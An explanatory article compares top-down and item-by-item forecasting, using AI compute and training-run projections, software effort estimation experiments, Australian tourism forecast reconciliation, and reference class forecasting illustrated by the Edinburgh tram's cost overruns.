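# Forecasting AI from total budgets or item by item: which is more reliable for investment and capabilities

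## Two ways to build a forecast of AI

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) predict how much companies will spend on it, how much hardware they will install and what the systems will be able to do. Investors, electric utilities and governments use them to plan. Forecasters build them in two ways. A top-down forecast first estimates a total, such as the number of AI chips in the world, and derives the parts from it. An item-by-item forecast, also called bottom-up, predicts each part separately (one company's spending, one data centre, one model) and adds them up if someone wants a total. The choice of method can change the forecast considerably, and it also changes what information the forecaster needs.

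### The largest training run of 2028

How large will the biggest AI training run be at the end of 2028, two years from now? A training run is the computation that turns data into a finished model, and its size is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating point operations, or FLOP. The largest run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's laboratory SpaceXAI (then xAI). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Laboratories disclose little about their newest models, so one of them may well have completed a bigger run since.

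A top-down forecast starts with the world's chips. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a Google TPUv7 as 2.3 H100-equivalents because it can perform about 2.3 times as many operations a second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the running stock grows at that rate for three years, it will reach roughly 250 million H100-equivalents.

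The next step is to work out how much of the total stock of chips goes to a single training run. OpenAI, probably the laboratory with the most chips, used 10 to 15 percent of the running stock at the end of 2025. Suppose the leading laboratory has 25 percent by the end of 2028, devotes a tenth of that to one run for 100 days, and gets 40 percent of the chips' rated speed. The run would take about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 80 times as much as Grok 4. The growth rate and OpenAI's starting share are based on data, but the tenth devoted to one run is a guess.

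An item-by-item forecast starts with construction sites. Epoch AI tracks large data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. In its June 2026 data, the largest expected site for each of five leading laboratories was as follows:

| Laboratory | Site | Expected capacity (H100-equivalents) | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Hyperion | 3.7 million | January 2028 |
| Google DeepMind | Goodnight | 2.0 million | October 2027 |
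| OpenAI | Stargate UAE | 2.0 million | January 2028 |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1.7 million | March 2028 |
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | July 2026 |

If Meta devoted all of Hyperion to one 100-day training run, again at 40 percent of rated speed, the run would use about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The two answers are within a factor of two of each other, partly by luck. Using a twentieth instead of a tenth would halve the top-down figure. Epoch AI's analysis of the largest sites stops in April 2028, so it leaves out any that open later that year. A laboratory can also spread one run over several sites.

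### What each method has to know

The top-down method rests on an identity:

*item = total × allocation share*

The allocation share is the fraction of the total that goes to one use. It is often the product of several fractions. If one laboratory has 25 percent of the world's chips and uses 10 percent of those for one run, the run's share is 2.5 percent. Growth rates multiply in the same way. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, the world's compute (computing power) grows 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it grows 1.5-fold, so that company's compute grows about 3.4-fold a year.

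The item-by-item method runs the other way:

*total = item 1 + item 2 + … + item n*

Here the forecaster needs no share but does need a complete list, because a missing item counts as zero. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute that five laboratories used at the end of 2025: 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These add up to 6.1 million, but between 12 and 16 million were running worldwide, depending on how long chips take to install. Smaller developers, video and image models, and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram probably account for much of the rest. The list of data centres is even less complete. It covered about 26 percent of the world's AI capacity in March 2026 because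 Epoch AI had looked for the largest sites rather than all of them, so it is a poor guide to the total, though a decent one to the biggest site. Even with a complete list, the forecaster has to work out how the errors combine, since independent errors partly cancel and shared ones do not.

The share is usually the least certain part of a top-down forecast. Google's total is fairly well documented, at about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. How Google splits it between DeepMind, cloud customers and its own products is not well documented, so Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A top-down forecast of one laboratory also tends to contain an item-level estimate. For OpenAI's share of 10 to 15 percent, analysts started with the electric power that OpenAI disclosed for the data centres it rents, converted it into chips,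 and divided by the world's stock.

### From money to capability

A top-down forecaster also has to choose which total to start from, in a chain that runs from money to chips to compute. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, and AI capex worldwide was approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Much of it comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest data centres. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They can turn money into chips only as fast as suppliers can make them. In late 2025 the tightest limit on supply was perhaps the fast memory that sits beside the processor, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Each delivered chip then needs a rack, cooling and about a kilowatt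 of electricity before it can run. Compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the fraction of that speed the software achieves, and the hours they run. Performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years, so the same spending buys more compute each year.

These conversions hold up reasonably well where someone can check them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 based on electric power, and at 1.64 million based on its reported $16.3 billion cloud bill. The same two methods agreed less closely for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000 respectively.

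The last step of the forecast, from compute to capability, is the least reliable. A laboratory divides its compute between serving users and research, and OpenAI split it about evenly in 2025. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, note that before the final training run that produces a released model, research compute also goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that are never released. Algorithms improve too, so forecasters use effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In 2024 Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to scale. But OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute because, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI had focused on new methods for the later stages of training. Even a perfect forecast of GPT-5's training compute could therefore have led to a wrong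 forecast of its capabilities.

### Limits and trends

People use "top-down" for two different kinds of reasoning about a total. One is a budget constraint, a total that the parts cannot exceed. In 2024 Epoch AI asked how large a training run the world's chip factories could support by 2030. Its central estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents available for training, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If the estimate is right, nobody will be able to carry out a run of 10³² FLOP by 2030. But it gives no reason to expect a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, because somebody would still have to want one and pay for it.

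A constraint is also little help in forecasting any one user's growth while there is slack. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's stock only tripled, which was possible because the five leading laboratories together used less than half of that stock. The constraint binds when one user can grow only if another shrinks or the total grows. In an example from Epoch AI, two laboratories together hold 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five, after which they can grow little faster than the world's stock. That limit seems to be getting closer. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, far faster than hyperscaler capex, which had been growing about 70 percent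 a year.

Some limits are more flexible than others. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* included a June 2026 finding that the capex of the five hyperscalers was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A company that could not borrow would have to stop there, but these companies can borrow, so the limit makes further spending more expensive rather than impossible.

The other kind of top-down reasoning extends a trend or draws an analogy for the whole. It shows what usually happens, but not what is possible. Epoch AI's 2024 study of training runs found that the compute used to train notable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, fourfold annual growth gives 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁵ by the release of Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimates that the models actually used 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. The projections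 are close, but the test slightly favors the method because the growth rate came from data that included the later models. With only the data from before GPT-3, the analysts would have had to choose a rate between threefold and sevenfold.

Extending the same trend of four- to fivefold growth a year from Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, gives another estimate for the end of 2028, a run of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run at the upper figure would occupy about 19 million H100-equivalents, or five Hyperions, for 100 days. The constraint allows this, since 19 million is under 8 percent of a world stock of 250 million. The obstacle is allocation, because even a laboratory with a quarter of the world's stock would have to commit nearly a third of its chips to a single run and link several sites to do it. Here the trend, the constraint and the list of sites are more useful together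 than any of them alone, because the gap between them shows which assumption must change.

### The inside view and the outside view

Both top-down and item-by-item forecasts can take either an inside or an outside view, though top-down is easily confused with outside and item-by-item with inside. An inside view uses the details of the case at hand, while an outside view uses the record of similar cases. Forecasters call those cases a reference class once they are complete and their outcomes are known.

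Extending the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales is a top-down forecast with an outside view, because it projects a total from its own past. The 2024 study of chip supply was also top-down, but it took an inside view, based on packaging lines, memory output and particular manufacturers' expansion plans. The forecast that Hyperion will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028 is an item forecast with an inside view, because it rests on evidence about one site. An item forecast can also take an outside view, ignoring the item's details. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), researchers from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI extrapolated from past record-holders to the leading machine of 2030, without needing to know who would build it or where. They projected that it would have two million chips, a hardware cost of $200 billion and a power demand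 of 9 gigawatts.

The two approaches can give different forecasts for the same item. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continues, the largest in mid-2027 should have close to 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's list of actual sites instead shows a pause, with nothing meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, at 1.1 million, until the second half of that year, when Goodnight and then a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should begin to close the gap with the trend. For a data centre due within a year or so, the evidence about individual sites probably deserves more weight, since a building of that size is hard to hide and takes a long time to put up.

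Plans for models are less reliable. SpaceXAI meant to release Grok 5, the successor to Grok 4, in the first quarter of 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) that it had still not appeared on 7 December. In November, Musk had suggested that it might need another two or three months. A forecaster who relied on each laboratory's announced dates for 2026 would have been wrong about Grok 5 by at least eight months.

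## Estimating the whole or adding up the parts: evidence from software and tourism

The delay to Grok 5 is ordinary for software. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) reports that projects take on average 30 to 40 percent more work than estimated, and the record shows no substantial improvement over the years. Overruns in transport construction are about the same size, according to *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* (Moløkken-Østvold, 2004). Software is useful for comparing the two methods because researchers have had people estimate the same project as a whole and part by part, then checked both estimates against the hours it took. Few people have done that for AI. Tourism allows a second comparison with far more data, since the same regions report new figures every quarter.

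### Seven teams and two projects

*Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (Jørgensen, 2004) describes an experiment at the Norwegian branch of a large IT consultancy. Jørgensen chose two of the company's projects, one just finished and one a few weeks from completion. Project A took 1,340 work-hours and Project B 766. Seven teams, each with an experienced project manager and one or two developers, estimated the effort for both projects from the written specifications. The teams knew nothing else about either project.

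Each team estimated one project item by item and the other top-down. Teams 1 to 4 used the item-by-item method on Project A, and Teams 5 to 7 used it on Project B. For the item-by-item estimate, the team divided the work into activities such as design, programming, testing and documentation, estimated each activity, and added up the results. For the top-down estimate, the instructions required the team to compare the project as a whole with earlier ones, without dividing it into activities.

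| Team | Item-by-item estimate (error) | Top-down estimate (error) | Similar past projects recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 1,920 hours (43%) | B: 1,344 hours (75%) | None |
| 2 | A: 1,054 (21%) | B: 960 (25%) | None |
| 3 | A: 1,152 (14%) | B: 860 (12%) | Two |
| 4 | A: 1,496 (12%) | B: 1,600 (109%) | One, hours forgotten |
| 5 | B: 1,168 (52%) | A: 2,200 (64%) | None |
| 6 | B: 760 (1%) | A: 540 (60%) | One, hours forgotten |
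| 7 | B: 1,070 (40%) | A: 1,500 (12%) | Three |

The item-by-item estimates were off by an average of 23 percent on Project A and 31 percent on Project B, compared with 45 and 55 percent for the top-down estimates. With three or four estimates in each group, one team can change the average a lot. Without Team 4, the average top-down error on Project B would have been 37 percent. Jørgensen ran no significance tests, saying he had designed the study to explore when each method works.

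The last column of the table is more informative than the averages. Only teams 3 and 7 recalled similar projects and how many hours those had taken. Their top-down estimates were within 12 percent of the actual figure, and they were the only teams that did better top-down than item by item. Teams 4 and 6 each remembered a similar project but not how many hours it had taken, and their top-down estimates were off by 109 and 60 percent. Team 2 was an exception to the pattern, since it did fairly well without recalling a similar project.

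The other teams had looked for similar projects to compare. These searches took up 19 percent of the top-down discussions, but the teams had no standard measure of a project's size, so they counted screens and interfaces instead. The company's database of completed projects couldn't be searched by similarity, and no team found a useful match in it. When the search failed, several teams broke the rules and began estimating the programming work separately, then settled on a total by gut feeling.

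Jørgensen advises companies to estimate item by item unless they have access to very similar projects. That seems sensible, but the experiment favored the item-by-item method in two ways. All the participants had used it before, while most had little practice estimating a project as a whole, and they had about 90 minutes for it, compared with 60 for the other method. The teams also tended to estimate too high, possibly because both projects were smaller than the company's usual work. Forgetting an activity lowers an item-by-item estimate, so in this experiment it could have made an estimate more accurate by accident.

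The teams underestimated their uncertainty with both methods. Each team gave a minimum, a maximum and the probability that the true figure would fall between them. The average stated probability was 86 percent, but only 43 percent of the ranges contained the true figure, three out of seven for each method. One of those ranges ran from 500 to 3,600 hours, which is too wide to be much use in planning a project.

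### Whether splitting a task reduces optimism

Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen found a difference in the other direction. In their experiment, twenty employees of a web-development company read a two-page specification and estimated how many hours the project would take, using whatever method they preferred. The project later took 2,365 hours. The ten people who clearly worked item by item gave a median estimate of 937 hours, which was 60 percent too low. The seven who clearly worked top-down gave a median of 1,260 hours, which was 47 percent too low. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

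Estimates differed more by the participants' jobs than by their methods. Project managers and programmers estimated 830 hours on average, while designers and the staff who dealt with customers estimated 1,345, a gap much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). Eight of the ten technical people worked item by item and only one clearly top-down, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the method from that of the job. Moløkken-Østvold suggests that programmers may also have had a motive to estimate low, because the company judged them partly on speed and a low estimate made them look capable.

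Omitted activities can help reconcile the two experiments. Five of the web company's employees attributed their low estimates partly to activities they had left out. Leaving items out lowers the total, which is harmful when people are already too optimistic but can be harmless or even helpful when they are too cautious. Most software projects overrun, so the web company's case is probably the more typical.

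Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks*, asked advanced programming students to estimate their own working time for whole projects and for the subtasks. According to Jørgensen, splitting the work improved accuracy in one of their two experiments and made no difference in the other. It did not reduce overconfidence. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1 percent tails of the students' estimates, whether or not they had split the task. Training in estimation did not help either, but a procedure that pushed the students to set generous upper and lower limits did.

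Psychologists have studied the same question with everyday tasks, because people commonly expect to finish sooner than they do, a tendency known as the planning fallacy. In several experiments, people allowed more time in total when they estimated each subtask than when they estimated the whole. Just listing the parts can have a similar effect. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes an experiment in which Kruger and Evans asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates. Kruger and Evans argued that people do not naturally think through a task in enough detail, so a list reminds them of work they would have missed.

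Later results were mixed. Hadjichristidis and his colleagues asked 152 students how long it would take to format a document. Students whose instructions mentioned the quick steps (italics and boldface) gave shorter estimates than those whose instructions mentioned a slow step (inserting phonetic characters) or no steps at all. In another experiment, people preparing for an imaginary date allowed more time if the question mentioned an early step (taking off their jogging clothes) than a late one (putting on the clothes they had chosen). Mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway had no effect. Carney (2023) found that splitting a task raised time estimates only when people saw the outcome as a matter of chance. Listing the parts therefore corrects optimism when it adds work the estimator had overlooked, but can increase it when it draws attention to easy steps.

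Jørgensen's *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* recommends estimating software projects both top-down and item by item. Top-down estimates are less vulnerable to forgotten activities and encourage people to look at past projects, while item-by-item estimates teach them more about the work. The two should be independent, he adds, because people tend to stick close to the first number they hear. Team 5 in his own experiment may have stuck close to its first number. It began Project B with a gut feeling of more than 2,000 hours, then worked through the activities and arrived at 1,168. Both members thought that was too low, but the project took only 766 hours.

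### How errors add up

Adding up the parts has one advantage that does not depend on psychology. If one item is estimated too high and another too low, the errors partly cancel in the sum. How much they cancel depends on their correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always move together.

Take *n* items of equal size, each with a typical error of σ (sigma) as a fraction of its size. If each item has size 1, the variance of the summed error is *n*σ² from the items themselves plus *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² from the pairs that move together. Taking the square root and dividing by the total size, *n*, gives the relative error of the sum:

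*error of the sum = σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)*

With a typical error of 20 percent per item, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between errors | Error of the sum, 5 items | Error of the sum, 50 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| 0.2 | 12.0% | 9.3% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 14.3% |
| 0.8 | 18.3% | 17.9% |

A longer list reduces the error a lot when the items' errors are unrelated, but hardly at all when their correlation is 0.8, because the error can never fall below σ√ρ however many items there are. Errors in forecasts of AI spending at different companies are probably closer to the high correlations at the bottom of the table, since all the forecasts depend on how much people want AI. The formula also assumes items of equal size. If one item makes up 60 percent of the total and four others 10 percent each, unrelated errors of 20 percent in each item produce an error of 12.6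 percent in the sum, compared with 8.9 percent for five equal items.

Averaging several teams' estimates of one project follows the same arithmetic as adding items, and Jørgensen's seven teams happen to illustrate both ends of the table. On Project A, four estimates were too high and three too low. The typical team was off by 32 percent, but the average of all seven estimates, 1,409 hours, was only 5 percent too high. On Project B, six estimates were too high and the seventh was almost exactly right. The average was 45 percent too high, the same as the typical team's error, so averaging did not reduce the error.

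Jørgensen advises splitting a project only if people can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole. The formula implies that this condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose someone can estimate a whole project to within 25 percent but each of its five parts only to within 40 percent. If the errors are unrelated, the sum will be off by about 18 percent, so splitting is still more accurate. The advantage disappears once the correlation between the errors rises above about 0.24. A misunderstood specification or an optimistic manager could easily raise it past that.

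A consistent bias does not cancel when estimates are added. If every estimate is 20 percent too low, so is the sum. Such a bias can arise even when each estimate is reasonable. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out in *When 2 + 2 should be 5* that people can safely add only expected values, meaning the averages over everything that might happen. Many estimators give the most likely value instead. Suppose a task usually takes 10 hours but has a one-in-four chance of taking 30. Its most likely duration is 10 hours, but its expected duration is 15. For ten such tasks, the most likely values add up to 100 hours and the expected values to 150. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all ten go smoothly and the work takes only 100 hours is about 6 percent.

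Ranges for individual items cannot simply be added to get a range for the total either. Suppose five items have expected values of 100 and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20. Each item has a 90 percent chance of staying below about 126, and these five limits add up to 628. But the total has a 90 percent chance of staying below 557, because all five items are unlikely to run high together. Someone who adds the upper limits will therefore set aside too much money. If the errors are highly correlated, the simple sum is nearly right.

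### Five ways to forecast Australian tourism

Software teams usually estimate a project once, but tourism offices forecast the same regions repeatedly and need regional forecasts that add up to the national total. *Hierarchical forecasts for Australian domestic tourism* (Athanasopoulos, Ahmed and Hyndman, 2009) compared five ways of producing such forecasts, using quarterly counts of the nights Australians spent travelling within the country between 1998 and 2006. One version of the data divided the national total by purpose of travel, then by state, then into capital cities and other areas, which gave 56 series at the lowest level. The other divided it by geography alone.

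The methods differ in how they deal with disagreement. A statistical model fitted to the national total and separate models fitted to the regions will almost never agree exactly. Take an invented country with three regions, where the model for the total forecasts 100 million nights and the regional models forecast 55, 44 and 11 million, which add up to 110 million. In the first of two past years, the regions had 39, 15 and 6 million nights, and in the second they had 49.5, 31.5 and 9 million. The five methods would give the following forecasts, in millions of nights:

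| Method | Total | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-by-item | 110 | 55 | 44 | 11 |
| Top-down, average of past shares | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Top-down, shares of past averages | 100 | 59 | 31 | 10 |
| Top-down, forecast shares | 100 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Optimal combination | 102.5 | 52.5 | 41.5 | 8.5 |

The item-by-item method keeps the regional forecasts and discards the national one. Two of the top-down methods keep the national forecast and split it among the regions using historical shares. One averages each region's share over the years, and the other divides the region's average nights by the country's average. A third splits the national forecast in proportion to the regional forecasts, here 55, 44 and 11 out of 110. Optimal combination uses all four forecasts and adjusts each so that the regions add up to the national total. In the version the three researchers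 tested, all four forecasts have equal weight, so in this example each moves by 2.5 million.

Optimal combination and top-down forecasting with forecast shares did best on the Australian data. Historical shares can do badly because they miss changes in a region's share. In the invented example, Region 2's share has risen from 25 to 35 percent and its own model forecasts 40 percent, but both historical methods put it at about 30. Historical shares can also miss seasonal changes, since a share averaged over the whole year is wrong for a region that is busiest in winter. Forecast shares can follow these changes while still using the national series, which is usually smoother than the regional ones.

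The result only partly supports top-down forecasting. The top-down method that did well needed a forecast for every region before it could divide the total, and the versions that needed no regional forecasts did worse. The comparison also covers only one country over nine years, with methods that extrapolate from past data. Where regional shares barely change, dividing the total by historical shares would be at much less of a disadvantage.

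### Making the total and the parts agree

Adjusting forecasts of a total and its parts until they add up is called reconciliation. Giving each forecast equal weight has an obvious drawback. In the example it cut the smallest region's forecast by 23 percent and the largest region's by less than 5 percent, without asking which of them was more likely to be wrong. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Through Trace Minimization*, give a method that takes the reliability of each forecast into account. It works as follows:

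1. Forecast the total and every part separately, and put the results in a list, *ŷ*. In the example, *ŷ* is (100, 55, 44, 11).
2. Write down how the parts add up, in a table of ones and zeros called the summing matrix, *S*. Its first row is (1, 1, 1), because the total is the sum of all three regions. The other rows are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), one for each region.
3. Estimate from past forecasts how large the errors usually are and how they move together. These variances and covariances form another table, *W*.
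4. Calculate the reconciled forecasts, *ỹ*:

*ỹ = S (SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹ SᵀW⁻¹ ŷ*

The raised T means that rows and columns are swapped, and the raised −1 means a matrix inverse. The method is called minimum trace because, of all the unbiased linear ways to make the forecasts add up, it gives the smallest trace, which is the sum of the error variances on the diagonal of the error covariance matrix.

If the errors are unrelated, the formula reduces to something anyone can do by hand. Each forecast absorbs part of the gap in proportion to its error variance. Suppose the variances are 10 for the total and 50, 30 and 10 for the regions, which conveniently add up to 100. The regional forecasts exceed the national one by 10 million nights. The total has 10 percent of the variance, so it rises by 1 million, while the regions fall by 5, 3 and 1 million:

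| | Forecast | Error variance | Adjustment | Reconciled forecast | New error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 10 | +1 | 101 | 9 |
| Region 1 | 55 | 50 | −5 | 50 | 25 |
| Region 2 | 44 | 30 | −3 | 41 | 21 |
| Region 3 | 11 | 10 | −1 | 10 | 9 |

The three regional forecasts now add up to 101. The national forecast hardly changes because it was already the most reliable information about the total. Its error variance falls only from 10 to 9, while Region 1's is cut in half. A good forecast of the total can therefore help even someone who cares about only one of the parts. If the regional forecasts were accurate and the national one unreliable, most of the adjustment would be to the total.

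These gains depend on unbiased forecasts and a decent estimate of *W*. With hundreds of regions and only a few dozen quarters of data, there are far too many covariances to estimate reliably, so forecasters simplify *W* or shrink its correlations towards zero. For a one-off project, nobody has a table of past errors. Jørgensen's suggestion of taking a simple average of the top-down and item-by-item estimates is a crude substitute. If the two are far apart, he suggests seeking more information first.

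Reconciliation also assumes that the list of parts is complete. Dividing all the world's AI chips among the five laboratories in Epoch AI's estimates would roughly double their estimated compute, so a forecaster would first have to add a sixth item for everyone else, with a large error of its own. If the total and the parts are wrong by the same proportion, they will agree, and reconciliation will not correct the error.

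### When the total is easier to predict than its parts

The economists Grunfeld and Griliches (1960) argued in *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* that detailed data can make a forecast of a total worse, even though anyone who knows every part can calculate the total. They compared one equation for a total with the sum of separate equations for its parts, using investment by large American corporations and fertilizer use in different regions. The single equation could explain the total at least as well as the separate ones.

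Their explanation was that nobody knows the right equation for each part. An economist might explain a company's investment by its market value and existing equipment, and leave out the state of the economy, which affects every company. Each company's equation then contains a similar mistake, and the mistakes add up when the results are summed. A single equation for all the companies uses their combined market value, which partly reflects the state of the economy, so it captures some of what the separate equations miss. Errors in individual companies' figures also tend to cancel in the combined data. The single equation would lose this advantage if every separate equation were correct and every figure accurate.

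A binding constraint can make a total easier to predict for a different reason. If two companies compete for a fixed supply of chips, forecasts of each may be badly wrong, but the errors have opposite signs and the companies' purchases add up to the supply. In the formula for adding errors, this is a negative correlation. Two equal items with errors of 20 percent and a correlation of −0.5 have an error of 10 percent in the sum, and at −1 the error is zero. Only someone forecasting an individual company needs to account for the competition.

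The argument for forecasting the total is weaker when a forecaster has information about the parts that is missing from the total. A signed contract, a factory closure or a building under construction may be obvious in one company's records but invisible in the combined figures. The argument is also weaker when one item dominates, because unexpected changes in that item then largely carry through to the total.

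Extrapolating a total can fail badly when its parts grow at different rates. Suppose an industry has sales of 100, with 90 from an old product growing 10 percent a year and 10 from a new one doubling every year. Total sales grow 19 percent in the first year, and a forecaster who extends that rate will predict sales of 239 after five years. A forecaster who projects the two products separately will predict 465, with more than two-thirds from the new product, and will be right if both keep growing at their own rates.

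## Using the record of past projects and past investment booms

In Jørgensen's software experiment, top-down estimates worked best for the two teams that remembered how many hours similar projects had taken. Reference class forecasting uses data on the spread of past results, instead of memory, to predict a new case or correct an existing forecast. The British government has required it for large transport projects since 2004. Economists now do something similar when they compare AI spending with earlier investment booms, although they have far fewer cases.

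### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. It is more specific than general optimism, since people expect their own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. Each student gave three predictions:

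| Prediction | Average number of days | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 30% |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 | 49% |

The theses actually took 55.5 days on average. That figure leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true bias was larger. The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer usually did (correlation 0.77). Someone who knew these results could correct a similar student's best estimate by multiplying it by 55.5/33.9, or about 1.6. An estimate of 30 days would become 49 days.

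People rarely make this correction themselves. When Buehler and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, the participants mostly described how the work would go and seldom mentioned how earlier work had gone. People also struggle to decide which past tasks are similar and tend to blame past delays on one-off causes. The bias disappeared when the researchers told participants to connect their past experience with their prediction.

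Experts make the same mistake. Kahneman belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from that stage. He recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The expert had already known about the other teams when he made his own estimate, but he hadn't used that knowledge.

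### The three steps

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, divides the method into three steps:

1. Choose a class of completed projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class, such as how far each project went over its budget.
3. Place the new project in the distribution.

Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi did this for the UK Department for Transport in 2004. For each completed project, they compared the final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, after removing inflation. The results became "uplifts", percentages that planners add to a new estimate:

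| Class | Completed projects | Uplift for 50% certainty | Uplift for 80% certainty | Uplift for 90% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 68% |

Half of the rail projects overran by more than 40 percent, and a fifth by more than 57 percent. A new railway with an estimate of £100 million therefore needs a budget of £157 million for an 80 percent chance of staying within it. Flyvbjerg recommends adding the median overrun, 40 percent, for investors with many projects, who can offset overruns on some with savings on others. Strictly, they should add the average overrun, which was 44.7 percent for rail, because the expected total cost of many projects is the sum of their average costs, not their median costs.

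Planners still price the track, stations and vehicles item by item, then add an uplift based on the record of past projects. If the original estimate leaves out something unusually large, a typical uplift will be too small.

### The Edinburgh tram

The engineering firm Ove Arup made the first recorded use of these uplifts in October 2004, while reviewing plans for Line 2 of a tram network in Edinburgh. The promoter was tie, a company owned by the city council. It had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingency and optimism. Arup started from the same base:

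| Forecast for Line 2 | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter's total | £255 million + £64 million | About £320 million |
| Arup, 50% certainty | £255 million × 1.40 | £357 million |
| Arup, 80% certainty | £255 million × 1.57 | £400 million |

The tram opened in May 2014, three years late. The council reported a cost of £776.7 million, but the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 25* gives a best estimate of £835.7 million, which includes items missing from the council's figure, such as compensation to businesses and the cost of borrowing. Either figure is about twice Arup's higher forecast.

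The comparison isn't exact, because the route changed. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 1*, Line 2 would have run from St Andrew Square in the city centre to the airport and on to Newbridge. The planners later split the network into phases and left Newbridge out of the first. The line that opened runs from the airport to York Place, just beyond St Andrew Square, so it covers most of Line 2. Some of the money probably went on designs and pipe diversions for stretches that did not open at that time, and the final cost also includes years of inflation.

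Arup had warned that its figures were probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for the estimate at the decision to build and Line 2 had not even reached an outline business case. An 80 percent figure also leaves a one-in-five chance of an overrun and does not show how large it could be.

The project then ran into problems that no early estimate had allowed for. The promoter had planned to finish the design and move underground pipes and cables out of the way before construction began, but it signed the main construction contract in May 2008 with neither job complete. In one 700-metre street, 302 pipes and cables were still in the way after the contractor had supposedly finished moving them. The cost of the construction contract rose from £239 million to £427 million, even though the line became shorter.

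The rail class did better when applied at the right stage. In December 2007, the council approved the project with a budget of £498 million for a line from the airport to Newhaven. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put the overrun at 52 percent after inflation, between the rail uplifts at the 50 and 80 percent levels. Adding 57 percent to £498 million gives £782 million, slightly more than the council's figure for the final cost. This comparison makes the method look more accurate than it was, because the money bought only part of the line. The inquiry expected the total to exceed £1,043 million with the extension to Newhaven, which the council priced at £207 million in 2019.

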